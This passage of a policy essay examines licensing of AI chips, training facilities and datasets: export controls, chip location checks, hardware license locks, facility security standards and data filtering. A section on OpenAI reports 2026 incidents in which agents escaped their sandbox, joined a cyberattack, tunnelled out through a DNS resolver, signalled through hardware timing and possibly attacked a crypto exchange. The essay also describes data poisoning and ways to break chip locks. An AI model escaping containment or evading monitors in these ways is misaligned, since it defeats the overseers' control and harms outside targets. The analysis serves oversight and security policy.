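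The new rule addresses a gap in the older controls, which let Chinese companies rent advanced chips located in other countries even though they couldn't buy them. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will supply a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or an embargoed country such as China. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or roughly 760 H100s, at one data center or across several linked ones.

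The requirement also applies to chips already abroad. If a data center takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs a license. Data centers that were already serving them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. BIS decides applications case by case.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. Identical racks of chips can therefore need different treatment depending on what the customer runs on them. Data centers and exporters can't get that information from the chips under the current system, so they have to investigate their customers.

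BIS also added a license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion too high. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt in those countries if the exporter reports the transactions. Another part of the rule, which comes closer to judging designs, requires factories that make or package advanced chips to presume that a design is for a controlled data-center chip. BIS reduced the ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is in certain countries.

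The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. An AI licensing agency could likewise end up with its name on decisions that other offices made.

### How much smuggling there is

Nobody outside the smuggling networks knows the total amount smuggled. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the smuggling as large-scale and a threat to the purpose of export controls. Cotton (2025), a Republican senator, wrote to the commerce secretary that Malaysia was "a high-risk transshipment point for illegal chip diversion", a year before BIS added the country to its list. He also credited Malaysian officials with starting to crack down.

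The largest recent figure comes from a criminal case in March 2026, when the Justice Department charged three people with illegally transferring $2.5 billion of American servers and advanced AI technology to China. This account is from Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency that draws on NBC. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) probably describes the same case. It reports that prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer that month for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

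These are allegations, and the figure is for one case. If each chip costs $35,000, including its share of the server around it, $2.5 billion would buy roughly 70,000 chips. Frontier developers typically train on a large number of chips, for example more than 100,000 H100s (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). A diversion of 70,000 chips could therefore matter a great deal if they ended up in one place.

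The Justice Department has described several cases in which chips went to one company and then on to China. An export license can accurately describe the first buyer and still fail to prevent this, because the resale happens after the license review. This is the main argument for checking where chips are after export.

### Checking where a chip is

Representative Bill Huizenga's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require such checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42-0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The committee's version would give the commerce secretary up to a year to require exported chips to have "a chip security mechanism that enables reliable verification" of whether someone has diverted them. In June, Huizenga offered a version for the House defense bill. That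 version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would begin with a government assessment of possible mechanisms.

A "mechanism" in these bills can be separate from the chip. Facility inspections, company attestations and location signals could all qualify, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, and its choice would largely determine how strong the law is.

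An attestation is only the company's word. An inspection is better, but the committee's version calls for "periodic" audits, and *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) points out that periodic inspections need not be random. A company that knows when the inspector is coming can move incriminating items off-site beforehand.

Location signals are based on how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. Such a reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur would show that the chip is not in mainland China. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer, unless someone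 has extracted the key and put it in another device near the server.

Companies disagree publicly about whether this is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do it, according to Newsroom America. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. Three security companies that develop location technology have also backed the bill in a letter to Congress, so both sides have a stake in the outcome.

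Tracking could also benefit honest exporters. O'Gara and colleagues argue that reliable location checks could let companies keep selling to countries that would otherwise face broad restrictions. Cotton suggested faster customs clearance for chips with anti-diversion features.

#### The defense bill in December 2026

On December 8 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text for the annual defense bill, which draws on the committee's June bill and a version the House passed in July. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes three sets of chip provisions in the text. One would require businesses to track their chips to combat smuggling, another would give Congress power over advanced chip exports, and the third, the MATCH Act, would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

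The provisions on congressional power come from the AI OVERWATCH Act, which Senator Jim Banks introduced in the U.S. Senate in April as *S. 4456* (2026). FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the act, says it would ban exports of the most capable chips to adversaries and create a fast track for trusted US companies exporting to allies. Chris McGuire, a National Security Council official under President Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the defense bill would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. The defense bill would also direct the Commerce Department to require licenses for remote access to AI chips.

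BIS imposed a license requirement related to remote access three weeks earlier, but a requirement in a statute would be harder to abandon because only Congress can repeal it. BIS dropped the diffusion rule with an announcement. The House could vote on the bill, a defense authorization, within days of its release, and Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. The bill's chip provisions concern exports and foreign access, so they would not create a license for using chips in the United States.

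### A license inside the chip

Export controls depend on people following the rules, or on officials catching those who don't. Under offline licensing, the chip would refuse to work without current permission. The process could work like this:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer gives each chip a unique identity and a copy of the licensor's public key. The licensor keeps the matching private key.
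2. The owner asks for a license for a particular chip, and the licensor decides whether the owner qualifies.
3. The licensor writes a short message that names the chip, the number of operations it may perform and the number of the license. It signs the message with the private key. Only that key can produce the signature, but the chip can check it with the public key.
4. The owner loads the signed message onto the chip. It could arrive on a memory stick, so the chip needs no internet connection.
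5. The chip checks the signature, the identity and the license number. A counter that only goes up prevents the owner from using the same license twice.
6. A meter subtracts operations as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops until the owner loads a new license.

A chip running at about 40% of an H100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Working constantly, it would perform about 1.04 × 10^21 operations in 30 days, so a license for 10^21 operations would last just under 29 days, or about two months if the chip were idle half the time. A smuggler who diverted the chip with a fresh license would get less than a month of full use before needing another license.

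A training run of 10^26 operations would use up 100,000 of these licenses. A developer with 100,000 chips would need one license per chip and could finish in about 29 days. With 25,000 chips, it would need four rounds over nearly four months. The licensor would see the requests and could refuse the next round. But a company using its chips to answer customers' questions would make much the same requests, since the meter counts operations without identifying their purpose.

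Petrie and colleagues propose a more elaborate version that could address this. They would seal the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which would sit between the chip and the outside world and could read all data passing in or out. The second processor could require a license only for certain work, such as computations above a set size. It could also block the chip if the owner failed to install an update about every three months. The licensor could shorten or lengthen that interval as needed.

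#### How close it is

Some of the required technology exists. Chips with "confidential computing" can already encrypt the data they process and prove certain facts about how they are set up. Frontier training spreads one job over tens of thousands of chips, however, and in April 2025, according to Petrie and colleagues, these features did not yet work for jobs spread over several AI chips, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support them.

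A complete system is further off. O'Gara and colleagues, drawing on a 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy, list many unsolved problems, including tampering, privacy, cost and the variety of chips and networks that developers use. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be. Since new hardware takes a long time to design and produce, a licensing law that relied on these locks from its first day would have very little to enforce.

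#### Can the owner break the lock?

A chip's owner has physical access to it, and may have a laboratory and plenty of time to attack it. Someone who extracts the chip's secret key, resets its counter or falsifies its meter readings can run it without permission. O'Gara and colleagues think the protection may need to withstand governments, which is much harder than stopping an ordinary thief.

The proposed defense is an enclosure that detects interference and wipes the chip's secrets. It could also blow many microscopic fuses to ruin the chip permanently. Even an imperfect enclosure can be useful. If an attacker has to spend a day in a laboratory on each chip, unlocking 100,000 of them is a huge project. A software flaw that unlocks every chip of the same design would be much worse, because the attacker would need to find it only once.

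The licensor's private key is an even more attractive target, because whoever stole it could issue unlimited licenses. Splitting the key among several institutions would make theft harder, but all of them would have to keep working together, and late renewals could stop legitimate users.

#### Who controls the switch?

Whoever can refuse renewals can shut down a company, a rival's research or an ally's data centers. A government might adopt the system to stop dangerous training and later use it against a critic or in a trade dispute. The power would be unusually easy to use, since officials would only have to let the licenses run out. The second processor could also be used for surveillance, because it can read data going to and from the chip.

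Petrie and colleagues would make the design open source so that outsiders could look for hidden functions. They would let the parties decide who sets the rules, from the chip's owner to a group of states acting together. The enclosure's self-destruct system would be separate from the second processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. To protect privacy, the processor could confirm a general claim, such as that training stayed below a limit, without revealing the exact figure or the data.

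They also discuss exempting some workloads so that no later rule could block them. This is probably the best protection against abuse, because it limits the licensor's power rather than relying on the licensor to use it well. A hospital's chips, for example, could keep running even if the licensor turned hostile. But the exemption would have to be narrow, or a thief could run a stolen model under it, and engineers would have to define the permitted work so that attackers could not disguise other work as exempt.

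### What a chip license can reach

One argument for licensing chips is that few of them would need a license. According to O'Gara and colleagues, fewer than one in 400,000 chips made in 2023 was a high-end data-center AI chip. Nvidia designs most of these chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, with equipment from a small group of suppliers that includes the Dutch company ASML. A regulator could deal with a few companies and leave phones, cars and most computers alone. Developers also need huge numbers of these chips to train a frontier model, so controls on chips can apply before there is a model to steal or misuse.

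But the chips are general-purpose. The same H100 can train a chatbot, forecast the weather or screen drug candidates, and licensing the chip would burden all of that work. An exemption for small users would spare most of them, though a determined developer could pose as many small users. Some customers have already linked large numbers of gaming chips for AI training, against Nvidia's terms of service, because those chips were cheaper or not covered by the export controls.

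Manufacturers also can't add a secure meter to chips they have already sold. New firmware, the low-level software that controls a device, might add weaker checks to some of them, but an owner that wants to hide how its chips are used has good reason not to install it. A rule for new chips would therefore take effect gradually, as companies replaced old ones, and would raise the value of unlocked chips in the meantime. China also makes its own AI chips, which would have no American lock.

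A chip license would do little about either failure in the invented case. The thief needs far fewer chips to run the stolen model than the developer needed to train it, and could perhaps buy them secondhand or rent them under a false name. The startup's triage assistant could suggest a dangerous dose even if its chips were licensed, registered and in the right building.

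## Licensing training facilities

A facility license would cover the site where thousands of chips work as one machine, including its networks, software and staff. An examiner could look there for the weakness that let the thief in the invented case copy the model before release. The license would not address the dosing error, which arose later at a startup that may never have used a training facility.

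When a developer rents a training facility, the law would have to decide who holds the license. The developer's staff, who are the most likely to mishandle the files, would escape review if only the facility's owner needed a license, but nobody would be responsible for physical security if only the developer needed one. The owner and the developer probably each need their own duties.

### What an examiner would check

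The United States has no such license, so this table lists what an examiner could reasonably ask for.

| Subject | What the applicant submits | What the examiner does |
|---|---|---|
| Physical security | Site plans, visitor rules, staff vetting | Compares entry logs with shift rosters and tries the doors |
| Network security | A map of every outside connection | Sends in hired attackers |
| Protection of weights | A list of every copy and who can read it | Tries to smuggle out a dummy file of the same size |
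| Isolation of training | Rules on what a model in training can reach | Tries to get online from inside |
| Power to halt a run | A shutdown procedure and the names of those who can order it | Calls an unannounced drill and times it |
| Records of large jobs | Logs of customers, chips and hours | Compares the logs with invoices and electricity use |
| Customer checks | Identity and ownership files | Applies under a false name |

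The weights deserve the most attention. RAND, a research organization, argued in a 2024 report that they embody a developer's whole investment in data, algorithms and computing, and that a thief who has them can abuse the model almost without restraint. Their size helps the defender. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, is a two-terabyte file, which could be copied out over a 10-gigabit connection in under half an hour. If the facility capped all outgoing traffic at 10 megabits a second, the transfer would take more than 18 days, which might give someone time to notice. The cap does not stop an employee from carrying the file out on a disk, so the examiner would also want to see searches at the exit.

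The level of security a license should require depends on who is likely to try to steal from the facility. At the top of RAND's scale, Security Level 5, a facility could plausibly defeat a top-priority operation by the world's most capable government hackers. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design at this level for facilities that run trained models. The design uses data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. Security Level 5 affects building construction and hardware orders, so companies have to start work years ahead. A law that required it immediately would probably close every frontier training facility in the country. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, recommends a standard that develops in phases, starting with current best practice and working up to defenses against governments.

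Existing security standards are a poor fit for frontier training sites, according to *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis by the think tank FAI. The analysis treats these sites as a distinct class of infrastructure because they hold so much value in one place, which attracts foreign governments and corrupt insiders.

In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, published a more specific draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), and took comments until late September. The draft covers access, management, computation and data storage. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), it leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel to a related initiative. An examiner who used only this draft would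 therefore not check those areas. The draft divides responsibility among the data center's operator, its tenants and the model's owner, but says most about the operator.

The NIST draft is voluntary, but Wiley Rein's lawyers point out that earlier NIST security publications became requirements in federal contracts, so this one may too. RAND has outlined several ways to enforce security standards on AI developers. The closest to a license is a government-enforced regime for high-risk developers. The others are a program that authorizes developers for federal use, an industry consortium that certifies its members, and self-regulation with government help.

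### The escape at OpenAI

Two incidents in 2026 gave these requirements a new purpose. In July, thousands of OpenAI's agents (models that can use tools and take actions) broke out of their test sandbox, a computing environment walled off from the internet and other networks. Hundreds of them then took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026).

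OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and, in August, described new controls in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It isolated any job that runs model-written code more strongly, and rearranged its networks so that breaking into one job or service would not be enough to reach the internet. It also extended automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output.

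On September 20 a model again escaped containment. OpenAI had given it an information-search task and no internet access, but it sent queries to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, which turns website names into numerical addresses. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown failed, however, and nobody halted the run by hand until about two and a half hours later.

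OpenAI stopped its top training work for 11 days. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company announced in October that its frontier models would train without live internet access and search a stored copy of the web instead. OpenAI then set teams of its strongest models to attack the new setup. Some escaped from the small virtual machines used as sandboxes, and others passed signals between separate machines through the timing of shared hardware. OpenAI sent fixes to the makers of the affected software and added monitoring for the hidden signals. It reported no easy escape that its monitors would miss, but it expects future models to find flaws it does not know about. The company said complete isolation is not yet possible because tests still need some outside connections to run and be monitored.

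The September fault was in the facility's network settings and its shutdown system. Testing the finished model could not have revealed either problem, and OpenAI never finished this model because it decided to train a replacement from scratch. A drill might well have exposed the broken shutdown system. An annual inspection would have been less likely to, because OpenAI had announced improved controls only a month earlier, and an inspector who visited the week of the announcement might have found them adequate.

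Nearly all of this account comes from OpenAI. Kahn writes that it is unclear whether the company has reported the full extent of the September lapses, because the research firm Transluce found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. A licensing agency could settle such a question by reading the facility's logs.

### Microsoft's proposal and the 2023 executive order

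The idea of licensing data centers came from industry. In 2023 Microsoft's *Governing AI* endorsed OpenAI's call to license the most capable models and argued that the government could not enforce those licenses without also licensing the data centers the models depend on. To get a license, a data center operator would have to meet requirements on cybersecurity, physical security and "safety architecture", and possibly show that it complied with export controls.

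The operator's duties would continue after approval. It would protect the models from attack and exchange threat intelligence with the developer and the regulator. For sensitive uses, it would check who was using a model. It might also report any job that looked like a large training run, so that the regulator could ask whether the customer had a license. If an AI system controlled critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, the operator would need its own means to intervene in case the application's controls failed.

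Microsoft compared this to banking, where "know your customer" rules require a bank to verify its clients' identities and watch for suspicious transactions. But Microsoft might have had a conflict of interest, because it had built a data center in Iowa exclusively for OpenAI, with more than 10,000 advanced graphics chips. It would have held a license, supplied a leading developer and reported on that developer. The blueprint would let developers license their own facilities, which makes the scheme fairer to rivals but means those developers would report on themselves.

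Congress did not adopt the proposal. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 took a weaker approach. It told the Commerce Department to collect reports on large computing clusters but gave the government no power to refuse one. Anyone who acquired or possessed such a cluster would have to report its location and total computing power. Until the department set its own definition, a cluster counted if its machines were in a single data center, were linked by fast connections and could perform 10^20 operations a second at their theoretical peak, which would take roughly 100,000 H100s.

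Under the order, cloud companies would also have had to identify foreign customers and report those that trained highly capable models, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished either set of rules.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a wider scheme. Cloud companies would verify any customer whose use passed a threshold, keep records, report customers that fit a high-risk profile and cut off those the government named. Egan and Heim measure the threshold in total operations because cloud companies can easily calculate these from the chip-hours they already bill. An H100 doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second does 1.44 × 10^18 in an hour, so a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million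 chip-hours. A customer's invoice would show that much use unless the customer split the work among several companies, so Egan and Heim want providers to cooperate with one another and with the government.

Export law has since made customer checks necessary again. The diffusion rule's approvals for data centers never took effect, but operators must identify their customers' parent companies to comply with the remote-access rule of November 2026. Nothing comparable has replaced the reports on domestic clusters. A data center in Virginia can train a model of any size for an American company without a license, although a data center in Malaysia may now need an American license to serve a Chinese company.

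### Nuclear plants

A nuclear plant needs separate approvals for its site, reactor design and operators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can approve a site before anyone has chosen a reactor, after studying earthquake and flood risks, the nearby population and emergency plans. It can certify a standard reactor design once, so that later buyers don't have to reargue the engineering. A company then needs permission to build and operate the plant, which originally took two licenses in sequence, though the NRC later offered a combined one. Reactor operators also need individual licenses. They must pass a written exam and an operating test, usually on a simulator, and keep training.

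Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia went through the newer process. The NRC issued the site permit in 2009 and the combined licenses in February 2012, soon after it approved the final version of the reactor design. Before loading fuel, the company still had to show that the finished plant had passed a long list of inspections and tests written into the license. The NRC accepted that the first reactor had done so in August 2022. During construction, inspectors found that workers had not properly separated safety cables from other cables. The design was sound on this point, so reviewing it further would not have revealed the problem.

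Site review covers a different kind of failure, one that depends on where a facility is built. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down as designed after the earthquake, but the tsunami then flooded the backup power supply and the cooling failed. The same reactors on higher ground would probably have survived.

An AI agency could divide its work as nuclear regulators do. It could approve a standard layout for a secure training cluster once and let many companies copy it. For each new building, it would check the location and then confirm that the wiring and settings matched the approved layout. OpenAI's misconfigured resolver was a mismatch of this kind between the intended setup and the actual one. The agency could also require personal licenses for people with authority to halt a training run, using drills in place of the reactor simulator.

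The main problem with licensing training facilities like nuclear reactors is that they change much faster. The Vogtle nuclear plant took 13 years to get from a site permit to permission to load fuel, while AI chips are out of date within a few years. Engineers may also change a cluster's software every day, whereas a reactor's layout stays much the same for decades. The agency would have to decide which changes need approval in advance and which the company can just record. If it required approval for every change, security fixes would be delayed too.

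### Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens

A closer comparison may be a laboratory that keeps anthrax, because there too the worry is that something valuable to an attacker will get out. The Federal Select Agent Program, run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture, keeps a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and a laboratory must register before it can hold them. This registration is really a license, because the government can deny, suspend or revoke it.

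The laboratory's registration lists the biological agents it holds, the work it does with them and the rooms it uses. The laboratory appoints a responsible official and writes plans for safety, security and emergencies. The FBI screens each person who will have access. The laboratory keeps an inventory and a record of who entered, and it needs approval before it sends an agent to anyone else. It must report any theft, loss or release immediately, and inspectors can arrive without notice.

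Sequencing a bacterium's genome can identify it but can't show who has access to it. In 2007 the CDC suspended research at Texas A&M University on select agents, the dangerous pathogens and toxins that the federal government regulates, after the university failed to report that a researcher had been infected with one of them, *Brucella*. Investigators then used records and interviews to find further violations that no test of the organism would have revealed, including missing samples and people working without authorization.

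Much of this could apply to model weights almost unchanged. A facility could register each frontier model it stores, name and screen the people who can read the files, and get approval before sending copies to another site. Duties to report theft and escape would have applied directly to OpenAI. According to TechSpot, its agents got into an Australian government website in June 2026, and the authorities heard about it only in September.

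Inventories are the weak point in both cases. A vial is easy to count, but a scientist can grow a new culture from a trace of the old one, and copying a file leaves the original in place. A log of who had access is therefore better evidence than a count. Registration also covers only what people declare. In 2014 workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus in Maryland, which was not one of the two places in the world authorized to keep the virus.

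### Splitting a run across sites

A licensing law must specify which facilities need a license, and the obvious test is the number of chips in the building. Suppose a developer wants to do a training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days, on chips that each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Each chip would complete about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in that time (7.776 million seconds), so the developer would need about 32,000 chips.

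If the law requires a license for any site with more than 10,000 chips, a developer that trains a model at one site with about 32,000 chips needs one. The developer could avoid the license by splitting the same run evenly over four sites with about 8,000 chips each, or by using one site with 9,999 chips and finishing in a little under ten months. Lowering the limit to 3,000 would only raise the number of sites needed to eleven, and it would cover many data centers that have nothing to do with frontier AI. Chips also keep improving. If each one were twice as fast, the developer would need half as many, so a limit should count operations rather than chips.

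The 2023 order had a similar gap. Even if all 32,000 chips were in one building, they would peak at about 3.2 × 10^19 operations a second, less than a third of the order's threshold for clusters. The order had to rely on a separate requirement that developers report large training runs.

Whether a developer can split a training run across sites depends on communication between them, because the sites have to combine their updates to the model during training. For a model with a trillion weights, an update at two bytes per weight is two terabytes, which takes 160 seconds to cross a 100-gigabit-per-second link. If the sites exchange updates after every 10-second training step, they spend nearly all their time waiting. If each site trains alone for 500 steps between exchanges, waiting adds only about 3% to the training time. Google DeepMind researchers published a method of this kind in 2023,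 although they tested it on small models.

Large companies already train models across multiple sites they control. Google trained the largest version of its first Gemini model across several data centers in 2023, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had linked AI data centers in Wisconsin and Georgia to work as one system. According to Wiley Rein, the NIST draft treats training across data centers as a way to use resources efficiently but warns that attackers could intercept traffic between them. Splitting a training run therefore gives the examiner more to inspect, including the cables between data centers.

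There is less evidence for training across scattered sites that have different owners and ordinary internet connections. In 2024, Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on machines in several countries. By the usual estimate, that took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of 10^26. That gap may narrow, but for now the developer most able to avoid a limit on each site is one that owns many sites. A law can address this by counting all the computing that one owner or one job uses. The November export rule already counts computing across linked data centers.

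### The enforcement objection

In the best-known case against AI licensing, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that malicious developers would ignore the requirement to get a license. The government would therefore have to monitor the places where training happens, and data centers would have to report heavy users. But training a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper, so the government would have to monitor more and more computers in more and more countries.

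As evidence of falling costs, they cite image recognition, where training a classifier to the same standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. They also cite Falcon, then one of the best open-source language models, which trained on 384 chips for two months. That would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million at the rental prices they give, and they expect a bulk discount to bring it under $1 million. They concede that licensing only the most powerful models is more feasible, but say it would gain a few years at most. They also argue that it would concentrate power in a few companies, and that a flaw in one widely used model could then affect thousands of products at once.

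Supporters of compute governance, the use of computing power as a point of control, reply that monitoring can be limited. Heim and colleagues argue that a cloud company can use its ordinary billing and technical data to gauge whether a job is training a model or running one, and how much computing it has used, without reading the customer's code or data. Only a few customers would be large enough to need monitoring. A cloud company can also cut off a violator at once, whereas nobody can take back an exported chip.

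Heim and colleagues acknowledge several limits. A provider can't currently tell what data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a required safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Customers might disguise training as something else, and companies could move to countries with looser rules. Much of the most advanced work also happens at the largest cloud providers or their close partners, so the provider would often be reporting on itself or on its best customer.

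Kapoor and Narayanan still have the better argument about the spread of capabilities. If the computing power needed to train language models fell as it did for image recognition, a run that needs 32,000 chips today would need about 730 in seven years, slightly fewer than the 760 or so that count as significant under the export rule. Egan and Heim would adjust their threshold over time, but raising it to follow the frontier would free dangerous older models from control, and lowering it would eventually cover ordinary businesses and universities.

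They were less convincing about the largest training runs, and events have since weakened that part of their case. A site with 32,000 H100s draws about 45 megawatts, so it is hard to hide from the power company. A data center's billing records identify its biggest customers without any new surveillance. Export law already requires data centers abroad to investigate their customers, although the rule is too new for anyone to know how well it works.

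Their essay also treats licensing as a way to keep powerful models out of the wrong hands. The OpenAI incidents happened at a known company that was not hiding its facilities, so an inspector could have visited, and it would not have mattered that criminals ignore licenses. Protecting weights from thieves is similar, because the developer wants to keep them safe and may only be spending too little to do so.

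A stronger objection is that licensing could concentrate the industry, because large companies can more easily afford isolation, guards and monitoring that increases computing by a fifth than new competitors can. A facility license should therefore apply only to very large runs and to sites that store frontier weights. A license limited in this way may have unusually broad support. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) describes himself as cautious about new regulation and doubts many of the other proposals for AI companies, but he calls much of training security "basic hygiene" and thinks concrete requirements make sense.

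## Certifying datasets and algorithms

Certifying the data and code for a training run in advance would allow the government to stop a dangerous model before there were any weights to steal. Both are hard to certify, because a frontier dataset is too large for anyone to read, and a valuable algorithm may be a few lines of code that an engineer can remember and take to a new job.

### Three certificates for a dataset

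| Certificate | What the applicant submits | What the examiner checks | What could slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful origin | Licenses, receipts and download logs | Whether the company had the right to copy and use the material | Pages copied from someone who had no right to post them |
| Fit for a stated use | The intended use and a count of cases by group | Whether each important group appears often enough | Groups that nobody thought to count |
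| No hazardous material | The filter, its settings and the documents it removed | Whether the filter catches known hazards | Rare or disguised documents |

An examiner often can't tell from the text in a dataset whether a company obtained it lawfully. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge ruled in June 2025 that training a model on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. The same novel could therefore pass or fail certification depending on where the company got it. A certificate of lawful origin would protect authors, and perhaps people whose personal data is in the dataset. It would do little for safety, because a model learns the same virology from a textbook whether or not the developer paid for it.

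The second certificate could have caught the dosing error in the invented case, because an examiner who counted the startup's test records by condition would have found no patients with kidney failure. The examiner should want many more of these patients than a representative sample of the hospital's population would contain. If 2% of emergency patients have kidney failure, a representative set of 5,000 records would include about 100 of them, or only five per drug if the assistant covers 20 drugs equally.

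The EU's AI Act sets a similar standard for systems it classes as high-risk, whose data must be "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose, and US regulators consider whether the test data for medical devices is representative. A frontier model's training data has no single purpose, so it has no population to represent. For these models, the certificate most relevant to safety is the one about hazardous material.

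### Inspecting trillions of words

Suppose a corpus has 10 trillion words in 10 billion documents. At 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year, one person could read 30 million words a year and would need more than 300,000 years to read the whole corpus.

Random sampling takes less work but is poor at finding rare documents. If one document in a million is dangerous, or 10,000 in total, a sample of 100,000 would miss all of them about 90% of the time. The examiner would need to sample about three million documents for a 95% chance of finding one. Even if all three million were clean, the corpus could still plausibly contain 10,000 dangerous documents. Far fewer can matter, since in 2025 Souly and colleagues planted a hidden trigger in models of several sizes, up to 13 billion weights, with only 250 malicious documents.

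Software can scan the whole corpus, so in practice an examiner would mostly inspect the filter. The examiner could test it with known dangerous documents, read some of what it removed, and look closely at borderline cases. To keep the developer from swapping the data later, the agency could record hashes of the approved files and rerun a short stretch of training to confirm that those files produce the weights in the developer's records.

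An examiner must test a data filter on documents that resemble the real corpus, because the filter that does best on artificial documents may be the wrong one to approve. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic compared six ways to detect text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The method that did best on artificial test documents took too much compute to run on the whole corpus, so they tried it as a second check on documents that a less demanding filter had flagged. The resulting model scored slightly higher on a test of dangerous knowledge than one trained with no filter.

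Some hazards are hard to spot even when someone reads the document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) recalls that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from scattered phrases in English web pages. Reviewers who removed French documents would have kept those pages. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open problem whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data that passed a filter.

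An inspector can also miss problems in text written by other models. In experiments reported in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), models misbehaved more often after training on records of AI agents at work, some of which included harmful actions. Removing those actions before training made no difference, even though an inspector who read the cleaned records would have found nothing left to remove.

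Outsiders currently can't check any of this at the largest companies. Stella Biderman, who heads the research group EleutherAI, told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that developers keep their training data secret because of competition and copyright concerns. OpenAI has reported filtering hazardous biology out of the data for its open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. But developers often don't disclose how much they removed, which makes their filters hard to compare.

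### Experiments with removing dangerous biology

In the largest public experiment, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on filtered and unfiltered text. For safety, they measured the models' "proxy" knowledge, which is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself.

The filter in EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* project first checked more than 400 million documents against a blocklist of about 6,000 terms, according to a blog post on the project. It flagged any document containing at least two of the terms. The strictest version of the filter removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. A milder version had a small AI classifier review the flagged documents from the final phase, and the classifier approved nearly half. Running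 the classifier added less than 1% to the computing used for training.

The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on the proxy material and about as well on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. The filtered models resisted this training through 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of related text. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

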